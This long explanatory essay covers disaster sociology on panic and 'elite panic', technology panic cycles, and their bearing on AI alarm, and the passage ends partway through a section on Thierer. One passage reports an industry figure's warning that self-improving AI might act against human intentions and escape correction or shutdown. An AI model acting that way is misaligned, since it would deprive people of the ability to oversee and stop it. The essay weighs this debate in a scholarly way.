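# Elite alarm and public resilience in the face of new technology

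## What the dispute is about

Elite panic is a term from the sociology of disasters for fear and overreaction among officials, executives and experts in an emergency, above all their fear that ordinary people will panic. That fear is much older than the term. In 1895 the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in *The Crowd* that a person who joins a crowd loses independent judgment and acts on impulse. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) recounts how military planners later drew on Le Bon when they predicted that bombed cities would collapse in terror. Sociologists who studied disasters in the field after the Second World War mostly found that people were frightened but stayed orderly and helped one another. The dispute has since spread from fires and floods to new technologies, and lately to artificial intelligence (AI).

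Two essays from the autumn of 2026 show how complicated the dispute has become. In September the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, classed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as the latest in a century of failed prophecies of doom. In November the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) took the other side in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He had told a wide audience in his book *Humankind* that people behave well in disasters, so readers who remember it could fairly wonder whether he has changed his mind.

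Mueller argues from predictions that did not come true and leaves aside how crowds act under threat. Bregman also argues from predictions, saying that forecasters who expected rapid progress in AI have done far better than the sceptics. According to Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Bregman's video of the same title ends by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to people. Foster calls this a ludicrous ending for a film about armageddon, which may be fair, but it shows that by "panic" Bregman means alarm rather than flight. The two writers could agree on every finding about behaviour in disasters and still differ over whether to consult the record of a century of doomsayers or that of a decade of AI forecasters.

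### What people mean by panic

The word itself causes much of the trouble. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, sorts its uses in research into five:

- the panic attack, a burst of intense fear in one person;
- mass hysteria, in which physical symptoms spread through a group without a clear medical cause, like the laughter that ran through schools and villages in Tanganyika in 1962;
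- panic flight, in which many people flee a real or imagined threat;
- moral panic, in which part of a population demands protection from a category of people it believes dangerous;
- a diffuse insecurity across a whole society, as in Europe during the mad cow scare.

Aguirre guesses that 75 to 80 percent of the research literature on panic uses the word in one of its two medical senses, and that 5 percent or less is about panic flight. Panic flight is the sense that matters in the argument about disasters.

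Dictionaries add to the confusion by including both a feeling and an action in their definitions of panic. The Oxford English Dictionary pairs excessive fear with injudicious efforts to reach safety, whereas the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, separates the two. A construction worker who was on the 34th floor of the World Trade Center's North Tower on 11 September 2001 described the stairwell as "a mass panic". Clarke argues that survivors who talk this way are usually reporting that they felt afraid, which tells us little about whether anyone behaved recklessly. Shoppers interviewed for *Is it really “panic buying”?*, a study of the first weeks of Covid-19, likewise used the word to describe empty shelves or fear and uncertainty, not people losing control of themselves. *Assessing the psychological impact of terrorism* quotes an even looser definition from Norwood, on biological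 weapons: "Panic really is when people do what we don't want them to do." By that definition, the authorities decide what counts as panic, and a family that leaves town before the evacuation order has panicked even if leaving was wise.

Mass panic, or simply panic, occurs when many people at once flee or otherwise protect themselves in ways that ignore ordinary social rules and make matters worse. Neither fear nor running is enough to count as panic, since the people who ran from the collapsing World Trade Center towers were acting sensibly.

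A moral panic is a wave of concern, out of proportion to the harm, about a group, practice or thing that people see as a threat to their society's values. When its object is a new technology, it is a technology panic. A moral panic need not involve physical flight, so evidence that people rarely stampede has little bearing on whether moral panics occur. Clarke, who thinks mass panic is rare, readily grants that societies overreact to witches, drugs and sex. Because a moral panic is by definition out of proportion to the harm, nobody can show that concern about AI is a technology panic without first showing how large the danger is. Calling the concern a panic is therefore not evidence that the danger is small.

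### Elite panic

Sociologists have applied the word "elite" to groups as different as bishops, lawyers and successful criminals. In arguments about panic, it means people with authority over a danger or over what the public hears about it, including officials, executives, recognised experts and leading journalists. Caron Chess and Lee Clarke, both then at Rutgers University, coined "elite panic". The writer Rebecca Solnit brought the phrase to general readers. She credited Chess and Clarke in an interview that the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpted in *Elite Panic* (2013).

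Clarke and Chess (2008) set out the scholarly version of the idea in *Elites and Panic*. They observed that people attribute panic almost exclusively to the general public, and they proposed three relationships between elites and panic.

Elites may fear that the public will panic. According to a note added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), officials and experts who knew that the late 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia might be coming decided against a warning because they thought one might lead to panic. People can hold such expectations without much confirmation. Health officers and medical staff interviewed for *Whose crisis?* associated a pandemic with public panic, although some of the behaviour they had in mind never appeared in the 2009 flu pandemic.

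Elites may also cause panic. At a football match in Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and 130 people died. If the crowd panicked, the police caused it, but Clarke resists calling the event a panic because the word shifts the blame onto the crowd.

Elites themselves may panic. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, exaggerated beliefs about looting and disorder served to justify a coercive response when a humanitarian one was needed, and many more people died as a result, according to research cited in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*.

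Katrina fits the strict definition of panic only loosely. Officials who treat survivors as looters are not fleeing, though they may well drop ordinary rules and make matters worse. Researchers who apply a strict test before saying the public panicked ought to apply the same test to officials, and some cases of elite panic would then be reclassified as prejudice or bad judgment. Clarke and Chess called their own argument "evocative, not definitive".

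Later work has added little firm evidence. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, looked for research on how "disaster myths", meaning beliefs about public behaviour that the evidence has refuted, affect the decisions of police, firefighters and other responders. Of the 21 sources that met their criteria, 13 were theoretical or conceptual papers, and only one directly compared the responses preferred by people who believed the myths and people who did not. Studies they cite from Japan and Britain found that professionals believed the myths about as much as the general public, or only slightly less. These findings do not fit well with the idea that elites have a distinctive contempt for the crowd. Officials seem to share the public's belief about panic, but they have the power to act on it.

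An expert who is simply afraid of a technology fits none of the three relationships. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in the autumn of 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself. Loss of control here means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Wang may be wrong, but he published his warning on social media, which is nearly the opposite of keeping bad news from a public that cannot bear it.

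### Four separate claims

People who want to deflate an alarm draw on four claims, often in the same breath.

The behaviour claim is that people under threat mostly stay orderly and cooperative. It is the best-known part of the case for public resilience, which is ordinary people's ability to keep functioning, help one another and recover under threat or change.

The track-record claim holds that past alarms about new technologies mostly proved exaggerated. Mueller's essay makes this argument, although many of the failed prophecies he cites concern war in general. The adaptation claim holds that societies adjust to new technologies and repair the harm as it appears. It concerns changes in laws, institutions and habits over years, whereas the behaviour claim concerns conduct over minutes or weeks. Schlott (2026) combines the track-record and adaptation claims in *Artificial Intelligence Is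 Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, when she appeals to history as a reminder that technology makes lives better.

The interest claim is that people who raise an alarm gain power, money or attention by doing so. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) applies it to everyone who tells stories of AI doom: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something."

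Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it is about to break. If the dam breaks, the residents leave in good order, nobody ever rebuilds the town, and the engineer loses her job, only the behaviour claim is true. If the dam stands, as it did after every earlier warning, but people trample one another as they flee, the town never recovers, and the engineer gains nothing, only the track-record claim is true. If the dam breaks, people trample one another, and the engineer is ruined, but the town rebuilds behind a better dam within five years, only the adaptation claim is true. If the dam breaks, the residents flee in chaos, and the town stays in ruins, but the engineer grows rich selling flood barriers, only the interest claim is true. One imagined town cannot show what usually happens, but it shows that evidence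 for one claim is not evidence for the others.

The same dam example shows why track records are hard to interpret. Suppose the town believes the engineer and drains the reservoir in time. The dam holds, and ten years later her warning looks like one more false alarm. A warning that people heed can look false afterwards because the harm never came, which is one sense of the term "prevention paradox". Any list of alarms that came to nothing may therefore include some that were right.

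The interest claim has a different weakness, which is that a speaker's interests do not show whether he is right. Nolan, in *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, grants that hustlers and grifters surround the AI industry, but points out that much the same was true of railways, electricity and the internet, which transformed the world anyway. Bregman notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast he admires, had no job in the industry at the time and "nothing to sell". A speaker's interests are a good reason to check what he says before relying on it, and that applies to people who sell reassurance too.

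### Harms that depend on the public's reaction

Whether officials have reason to fear the public's reaction depends largely on the kind of harm. A bank that owes its depositors $100 million might keep $10 million in cash, which is plenty on an ordinary day, and lend out the rest. If a rumour brings in depositors who want $20 million by noon, the bank cannot pay them from its cash, however sound its loans are. Anyone who expects the others to come therefore has a good reason to get there first, so the expectation of a run is enough to cause one. Before the year 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, Alan Greenspan, chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that the public would rush to withdraw its money. Clarke lists this among the ways in which officials perpetuate the image of a panicking public. That is a little unfair to Greenspan, because depositors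 can cause a run by calmly withdrawing their money, without panicking in the strict sense.

A convincing statement can save a sound bank, but it cannot make poison gas less toxic. According to Clarke, US Army representatives asserted that none of the chemical weapons they were destroying could escape into the environment. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then assured everyone that there had been no danger. Public reaction does affect how many people breathe leaked gas, and Clarke's concern is that residents who have learned to distrust the Army will not listen when they need to.

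Good behaviour has similar limits. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, and most at first filed calmly towards two side exits. Screaming and pushing began only when smoke and flames came in. Clarke concludes that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have survived if they had felt some urgency sooner. The slow start is consistent with normalcy bias, the tendency to disbelieve or play down a warning and carry on as usual.

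Many dangers depend only partly on how people react to them. An infection is real whatever anyone thinks of it, but how far it spreads depends on what people do. Even Palladium, which otherwise scorns the fear of panic, concedes that findings from other disasters may not hold where strangers can infect one another. AI poses some dangers that depend on people's reactions and some that don't. A forged video about a failing bank does damage only if depositors act on it. Loss of control over AI would do harm however people reacted, though public pressure beforehand might make it more or less likely.

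People weigh all this differently and reach three positions. The first is that the public copes while officials panic, so those in charge should tell people the truth early and treat them as partners. The second is that alarm over new technology recurs and fades as societies adjust, so the latest alarm should be given little weight. The third is that people and institutions usually ignore sound warnings, and that too little alarm has done more harm than too much.

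## The case that the public copes and officials panic

Confidence that the public will cope rests mainly on fieldwork. The Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, has studied natural and technological disasters since 1963. Its co-founder, the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could find only "a very few marginal instances" of anything that might be called panic.

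Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, reported that survivors search for relatives and dig out neighbours, and typically carry out more than 90 percent of rescues themselves. They find food and shelter with family and friends, and turn to relief organisations almost last. He also reported that crime nearly always falls.

Research on building fires also suggests that the public copes. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) reports that P. G. Wood gathered interviews and questionnaires from more than 2,000 people caught in 952 fires. Most tried to get out, fight the fire or warn others. About 5 percent did something that increased their own risk, but Wood found no evidence of irrational, antisocial behaviour. Newspapers can badly exaggerate panic. When Hurricane Carla approached Texas in 1961, headlines reported more than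 100,000 people fleeing "in near panic", but 70 to 80 percent of the people on Galveston Island stayed where they were, and some boasted of beach parties.

### When people do panic

None of these researchers claims that panic flight never happens. Auf der Heide lists four conditions that must usually hold at once: people see an immediate threat of being trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, notes that people who have no hope of escape, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, do not panic.

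Most disasters lack at least one of the four conditions for panic. A hurricane usually gives days of warning and leaves the roads open for a while. After an earthquake there may be nothing left to flee, and neighbours arrive within minutes. A fire in a crowded nightclub can meet all four, and Quarantelli named nightclubs and hotels as more likely settings for panic than a town hit by disaster.

The list explains why panic is rare better than it predicts when panic will occur. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, cites a 1951 study by Tyhurst of adults who learned that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was about to hit. Only 12 to 25 percent fled. The rest mostly moved about aimlessly, which is hardly panic but isn't coping either. Armies have sometimes fled in panic with open country behind them, so panic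 doesn't always require closing exits.

### A fire, a crush and a burning skyscraper

Newspapers reported panic at the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire, with one British headline reading "A Killer Called Panic". The sociologist Norris Johnson examined interviews and observations in police records and found that people had mostly kept to their social roles and ordinary courtesies (*Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, 1987).

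The details support him well. The Cabaret Room, where nearly all the victims died, held three times as many people as its exits could handle. According to Aguirre, some people pushed, yelled and jumped over tables when locked doors forced them to turn back against the flow. Even then, most people stayed orderly, and some went back into the burning building to look for relatives. In a survey of survivors, 76 percent of patrons said that staff had helped them get out, though the staff had no fire training. The comedians on stage continued their act after the fire was announced. Auf der Heide finds it ironic that people whose lives depended on speed sometimes seemed more concerned with preventing panic than with getting everyone moving.

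Two years later, 11 people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, where about 8,000 people were waiting to get in. In *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, Johnson (1987) analysed transcripts of interviews with concertgoers and with police who had been on duty. He found that people tried to help those around them, and that most of the struggling came from people trying to get out of the crush. The press had described fans stampeding over one another to get inside. Clarke adds that about 25 people fell and that others formed a human cordon to protect them. People further back, who could not see what had happened, kept pushing until the cordon gave way.

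At the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, almost everyone below the floors that the planes struck survived. Clarke gives much of the credit to a calm evacuation. Aguirre summarises Connell's study of survivors' accounts in newspapers, which found that people went down the stairs in single file, did not cut in, and passed information and supplies up and down the line. Ferries and tugboats carried hundreds of thousands of people across the harbour in an unplanned evacuation, and the Coast Guard relaxed its passenger limits to allow this.

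Much of this evidence comes from survivors, who may not know what happened to the people who died, or may not want to say. The 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island offers a partial check. Smoke filled the building in under a minute, and 100 of the 465 people inside died. The state's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies had none of the blunt-force injuries that people fighting their way to a door would presumably cause. Survivors said that they had not panicked but that those around them had.

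### Why order holds

Clarke's explanation is that people still follow everyday social rules in an emergency. "People die the same way they live", he writes, meaning among friends, relatives and colleagues, and by the same standards of decency. *Everyone for themselves* (2018), a comparative study of emergency survivors, credits Johnson with a version of this view and says it explains small things such as courtesy and respect for the elderly in crowds escaping fires.

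Mawson argues that attachment leads frightened people to move towards the people and places they know, even when that takes them closer to the danger. In his view, company calms them, and people who are alone or among strangers are more likely to flee. Jonathan Sime found some support for this in the 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man, where people's ties to others strongly influenced which exit they chose.

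Neither explanation accounts very well for people who risk their lives for strangers. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues studied accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses of the London bombings of July 2005. Survivors described feeling united, and some took risks to help strangers while they still believed they were in danger themselves. Drury argues that shared danger leads people to think of themselves as "us" rather than "me", so they see a stranger in the same carriage as one of the group.

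These explanations are compatible, and their effects are hard to separate because a real crowd usually has friends, strangers and ordinary manners at the same time. But Mawson's explanation has a testable consequence. If people look for one another before they look for the door, large groups should do worse, and in the two nightclub fires they did. Aguirre reports a correlation of 0.79 between group size and the chance of dying at the supper club, and 0.86 at the Station. When the Station fire began, many women were near the stage while the men they had come with were at the bar, so couples crossed a room full of smoke to find each other. Patrons who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate. Aguirre cautions that researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the correlation.

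Following everyday rules in an emergency can also get people killed. In the fire at King's Cross underground station in London, some victims died because they tried to leave by their usual exits. The claim that crowds stay orderly is therefore less relevant to safety than it seems, because an orderly crowd may still need someone to tell it, loudly and early, to leave by a different door.

### How officials go wrong

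Fear of panic can delay that instruction. Auf der Heide found writers on fire safety who recommended telling people in a burning building as little as possible and continuing normal activities until the last moment. One suggestion for places of entertainment was that the band should keep playing. *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, a review of several major fires and the Hillsborough football crush, also links late public warnings to misconceptions about panic. The utility at Three Mile Island played down its 1979 nuclear accident because it feared panic.

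In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Officials withheld information from journalists because they feared widespread panic. The coverage that followed was shallow and contradictory, and alarmed people anyway. Clarke and Chess used their research on the attacks to illustrate how elites and panic are related.

The officials' worst mistake in the episode, however, was about spores, and a better opinion of the public would not have corrected it. Health officials believed that spores could not escape from a sealed envelope, so the Brentwood mail centre in Washington stayed open for six days after a senator's aide opened a contaminated letter. Two postal workers from Brentwood died.

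Hurricane Katrina is the stronger case. After the storm flooded New Orleans in August 2005, politicians and journalists repeated stories of mass violence that mostly turned out to be false. Two days after landfall, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and go after looters, while people were still stranded in flooded houses. Four days later, police officers shot six unarmed civilians on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist of disasters, describes elite panic as fear of disorder; fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants; obsession with looting; willingness to use deadly force; and action based on rumour. Her description fits New Orleans closely but hardly fits the anthrax case, where nobody feared looting, so the two best-known American examples of elite panic may not have much in common.

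Some looting did take place in New Orleans, but this does not contradict the research. Quarantelli limited most of his findings to disasters that strike a single community, and said that larger catastrophes differ in kind. Auf der Heide warns that a disaster will not completely eliminate crime in a high-crime district. The police decision to take rescuers off the job was still indefensible, because it endangered far more people than looters did.

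Quarantelli's work gives little support to the idea that officials panic. He concluded that most problems in an emergency lie with the organisations trying to help, not with the victims. But he also found that officials in key posts stay at work despite worrying about their own families, and that agencies quickly do what they know how to do. They struggle more from confusion than from fear, because they lack information and nobody is responsible for unfamiliar jobs, such as compiling a list of the missing. He also warned against romanticising the public, since neighbours can pull someone from the rubble but cannot perform major surgery, restore power or test the water for pollution.

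### The same research, different politics

Rebecca Solnit gave this research a political meaning in *A Paradise Built in Hell*. In an interview that Schneier excerpted, she says elites believe human nature is selfish and monstrous, and that she sometimes thinks they are describing themselves. She sees disasters as moments of popular power. Her main example is the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, after which public anger at one-party rule helped revive civil society.

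In 2020 the conservative magazine *Commentary* published James Meigs's "Elite Panic vs. the Resilient Populace", which used the same research to criticise how officials were handling Covid-19. Libertarians had used the research earlier. A Cato Institute blog post took up Solnit's complaint that the powerful picture ordinary people as either wolves or sheep, and Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* cited Clarke and Chess to argue that the scaremongers of 2009 were governments and the media.

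Solnit wants more collective action from below, and libertarians want less government. The fieldwork can't settle that disagreement, since nobody can work out how to regulate a vaccine from the finding that neighbours dig each other out of collapsed houses. But the fieldwork is evidence against some leaders' assumption that order depends on force. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* argues that solidarity among citizens is itself a threat to elites, who feel distant and helpless while other people take charge. That may be true of some governments, but the research falls well short of showing that it explains officials' motives in general.

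The swine flu example also shows a weakness in the term "elite panic". Critics fault officials in the anthrax case for telling the public too little, and in the swine flu case for frightening people needlessly. If the term covers both, a critic can apply it to almost any official who turns out to have been wrong. Even the Katrina rumours do not fit it neatly. A reader who commented on Schneier's post recalled that the writers he had seen exaggerating the violence were attacking the authorities for letting it happen, not sneering at the poor.

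### How far the evidence reaches

Clarke concedes that nobody has fully surveyed disasters, so there is no statistical estimate of how often panic occurs. The 700 field studies cannot provide one. If most of them concerned floods, storms and earthquakes in which the four conditions were never all present, they are weak evidence of what happens when all four are. The evidence for that comes from a much smaller number of fires and crushes.

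One of the few direct observations is also among the hardest to reconcile with the defenders' case. D. D. Smith happened to be in a crowded room at the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there on 17 July 1974. He watched what people did and interviewed survivors. He judged that 20 of the 80 people in the room panicked and another 20 acted in a confused manner. He also saw groups restrain their own members from dashing out. A quarter of the room is well above "marginal", although this was one small event and the label of panic rests on Smith's judgement.

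The defenders have had more success with another awkward case. On 3 March 1943, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of Bethnal Green underground station in London, which served as an air-raid shelter. The official inquiry blamed a loss of self-control after people mistook British anti-aircraft rockets for German bombs, and even writers who doubt that mass panic is common have treated Bethnal Green as an exception. *Beyond 'stampedes'* (Barr, Drury and colleagues, 2023) analysed all 85 declassified transcripts from the inquiry and concluded that only a small minority had misheard the rockets, and that people had good reason to hurry because recent raids had made the danger real. A woman fell near the bottom of a badly lit staircase with no central handrail, and several hundred people kept trying to enter because they did not know the way was blocked. Barr and colleagues set out to test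 criticisms of the panic theory, and one person did the coding, so a second team might read some statements differently. Their account still explains the deaths better than the inquiry's, because a few people's mistake about the noise cannot explain why the majority surged.

A more basic objection is that the researchers define panic so narrowly that they could hardly find any. Auf der Heide requires flight that is irrational, groundless or hysterical and that shows complete disregard for others. A man who shoves past strangers while pulling his wife along would not count as panicking. Clarke, describing the supper club fire, points out that people did not hit one another with chairs, which is a low standard of good conduct. Barr and colleagues object to the word "panic" because nobody can say clearly what a reasonable reaction would have been in an emergency. This is a fair criticism of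 people who see panic everywhere, but it also applies to their opponents, who cannot claim that a crowd did not overreact if nobody can tell whether it did.

Quarantelli himself told Clarke that he no longer thought panic should be a concept in social science. Dropping the term strengthens the defenders' case, because many of their findings don't depend on how panic is defined. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92 percent of the families who evacuated left together. The staff of the supper club went back into the fire. These facts count against the picture of a crowd in which everyone fights for himself, whatever a critic calls the general mood.

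Quarantelli had described the rare person who does panic as self-centred and "nonsocial". In a 2025 review of the field, Aguirre argues that later studies of evacuations do not support even this, because people in flight mostly keep to their groups and head for places they believe to be safe. He aims much of his criticism at engineers and computer scientists who simulate evacuations. His search found 1,580 papers on such simulations, about a quarter of which mentioned panic. One influential model assumes that frightened people copy the crowd. In controlled experiments, however, Haghani and Sarvi found that people tended to avoid the exit that most others were using, and greater urgency did not change this. The volunteers knew they were not in real danger, so the result is suggestive at best.

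Aguirre would keep the word "panic" and redefine it as collective behaviour organised around new norms and relationships. This definition fits his evidence, but officials who keep quiet for fear of panic are not worried about people forming new norms, and hearing that panic is rational would probably not reassure them.

Most of the research also concerns dangers that are local, visible and brief. Auf der Heide notes that most field studies come from the United States, and that communities may become less united when they face long-term contamination by hazardous substances. When the threat is unfamiliar or invisible, as in a chemical or radiological accident, people sometimes assume the worst from a vague warning and leave without waiting for orders. He also gives two examples of people staying calm in the face of such threats. After the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, one passenger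 recalled people walking a little faster than normal, without pushing. The influenza of 1918 killed more than half a million Americans, yet people did not flee the cities in panic, and volunteers carried food to the sick and drove nurses on their rounds. Auf der Heide admits that there is little data on these dangers, and two examples are weak evidence about how people respond to them in general.

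### Bank runs and empty shelves

People can also follow all the ordinary rules and still do serious harm together. Johnson also studied a 1985 run on the Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati. He found that depositors largely followed social norms and that any competition between them stayed within rules. The bank still failed. The run spread to other savings institutions, and the governor of Ohio temporarily closed about 70 of them.

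On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, mostly online. By the next day, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more. The bank had lost heavily on bonds, and more than 90 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance. A company treasurer with wages to pay who moved her firm's money that afternoon was doing her job, although her withdrawal helped to bring the bank down.

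Stockpiling works in much the same way. Suppose that 1,000 households each buy a pack of toilet paper every ten days, so the local shop sells 100 packs a day, and it keeps 300 in stock. One morning, news of an epidemic leads 400 households to want one spare pack each. The shop runs out by the evening, even though nobody has bought more than one pack or jumped the queue. Palladium is right that New Yorkers did not fight duels over toilet paper in 2020, but the other customers' good manners did little to help a family that needed some and found none.

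Bank runs and stockpiling make matters worse without breaking ordinary social rules, so the sociologists can fairly say that these are not panics. They have also said little about either one. Quarantelli's 2001 article leaves financial panics to economists, and Aguirre mentions crowds outside banks only in passing, as an instance of mass hysteria leading to panic flight. That description seems inconsistent with the rest of his review and with what Johnson found in Cincinnati.

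Honesty does not always help against a bank run. The run on Silicon Valley Bank began after the bank announced, truthfully, that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed to raise new capital. Secrecy would only have postponed the problem, because the losses were real. Two days after closing the bank, the authorities guaranteed all of its deposits, including the uninsured ones, which gave customers of other banks less reason to withdraw their money.

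## The case that alarm over new technology repeats and fades

Disaster research examines what people do once a danger has arrived, but other writers doubt that most of the dangers predicted from new technologies will arrive. They rely on the track-record claim, that past alarms about new technologies mostly proved exaggerated. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, by a group of psychologists critical of their own field, argues that once a technology is in mass use, early concerns about it prove "overinflated and then inaccurate".

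*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study of why people blame new things for corrupting the young, cites early alarms from Socrates, who thought writing would make learners forgetful, and Conrad Gessner, who complained in 1565 about the flood of information from the printing press. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones.

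### Orben's cycle

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared these children to chronic alcoholics. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

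Orben's cycle has four stages, the first of which she calls "panic creation". A technology takes up more and more of children's time while adults are already worried about something else, such as youth crime, and people connect the two. She puts some of the blame on technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one study she cites, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way tend to expect technology to bring either utopia or ruin.

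The next stage is "political outsourcing". Politicians benefit from taking up the worry because it lets them appear as champions of children, and they leave scientists to find the answers. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to children's maladjustment, and Senator Estes Kefauver became prominent by investigating comics. New restrictions on comics followed, but adolescent aggression continued.

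In the third stage, "wheel reinvention", researchers start with the broadest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Preston asked this about radio and anxiety, and later researchers asked it about video games and aggression. After some years they find that the answer depends on the child and on what the child watches or plays, and that troubled children may seek out the technology. Then a new technology arrives and they go back to the broadest question, even though researchers in the 1930s had already looked at how the effects of films varied with age, sex and experience. Orben thinks this happens because the field grew up around practical problems and has no shared theory to carry findings from one technology to the next.

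By the fourth stage, "no progress; new panic", the research has come too late to guide policy and attention has shifted to a newer technology. Orben says that people moved on from their worries about radio, comics, television and video games without evidence having settled them.

This last point is a problem for the track-record claim, whose defenders like to cite Orben. If parents stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, we can't infer from the end of the worry whether radio was harmless. It probably was, but showing that requires evidence about radio. Orben also chose examples of concern about children's leisure that now look quaint, and did not count how many technological warnings of all kinds came true.

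She also does not recommend waiting for the alarm to pass. She expects that some harmful technology will eventually appear, and she takes seriously David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. She suggests that governments act early on incomplete evidence, monitor the results, and prefer technologies that are easy to correct.

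### The Tech Panic Cycle

Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, do recommend waiting. Their model in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* also has four stages, but it follows the level of public fear over time instead of the work of researchers.

During "Trusting Beginnings" only inventors and specialists know the new tool, and fear stays low until critics sound the alarm. During "Rising Panic" journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread the fear until it reaches a "height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins when the public starts using the tool and finds it useful. In the last stage, "Moving On", critics turn to something newer.

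Recorded sound is one of Grady and Castro's cases. In 1878 the *New York Times* feared that people would no longer speak freely at home, and suggested that something should be done to Thomas Edison "with a hemp rope". The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that the phonograph would ruin singing. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and Grady and Castro note that racism fed these stories. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records. A poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union later agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Americans now spend far more on live music than they did in the 1970s.

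Grady and Castro conclude that the fears about jobs were unfounded. Cinema musicians may have had reason to disagree, because silent films had needed live musicians and sound films did not. The royalties also fit the adaptation claim better than the track-record claim, because the union won them by complaining about a harm.

Film is Grady and Castro's most interesting case. Herbert Samuel, the British Home Secretary, blamed the cinema in 1916 for much of a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that films on the whole prevented more crime than they caused. But British censors had been working since 1913, and their rules had grown from two to seven by 1926. Grady and Castro say in their introduction that policymakers did little to restrict earlier creative technologies, but they then describe heavy regulation of films in both Britain and the United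 States. So the case cannot show that fears fade when governments leave a technology alone. Samuel's original fear was probably mistaken, but a defender of the censors could claim that he changed his mind because censorship had worked.

Grady and Castro use these histories to argue that governments should put off laws aimed at generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music, until the last stage of the cycle. But a dangerous technology would pass through the first two stages in the same way as a harmless one, with little fear while few people knew of it and much more once many did. A minister therefore cannot tell from rising fear whether a technology is dangerous, and if it is, the stage at which their advice lets her act might never come. Grady and Castro accept that some past concerns were legitimate, and they approve of age ratings for films. They also say that society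 often adapted to reduce the risks, but some of that adapting consisted of rules that people made while they were still worried.

### Bicycles, railways and a filmed train

Writers who argue from the track record of past alarms rely heavily on a few funny stories, and the evidence for some of them is weak. Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, once said that nobody was upset when bicycles appeared. Grady and Castro correctly reply that newspapers said bicycles drove people insane and deranged women. The British doctor Arthur Shadwell also wrote in the 1890s about "bicycle face", a strained expression that cycling supposedly gave people, but other doctors of the time dismissed the idea and recommended cycling for health. The surviving articles show that the idea was published, but not how many readers believed it.

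The evidence for medical alarm about "railway madness" is mixed. Victorian doctors did diagnose "railway spine", a set of pains and nervous troubles, but they were responding to real train crashes, and historians often treat the diagnosis as an early encounter with psychological trauma. Historians have looked for but not found the report behind a more popular story, in which Bavarian doctors warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would drive passengers to delirium.

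As Grady and Castro say, the story that a Paris audience fled from a film of an approaching train in 1896 is a legend. The film historian Martin Loiperdinger looked for contemporary reports of a panic and found none. The story presumably survives because people like to think that earlier audiences were simple. Anyone who tells it to prove that past fears of technology were silly is imagining a panic by ordinary people that never happened, which is the mistake Clarke attributes to officials.

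### Technopanics and inflated threats

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, turned the track-record claim into a legal and political argument in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. A response can meet this definition without being excessive. Thierer accounts for excess with a second term, "threat inflation", which comes from the study of foreign policy and refers to attempts by elites to raise more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

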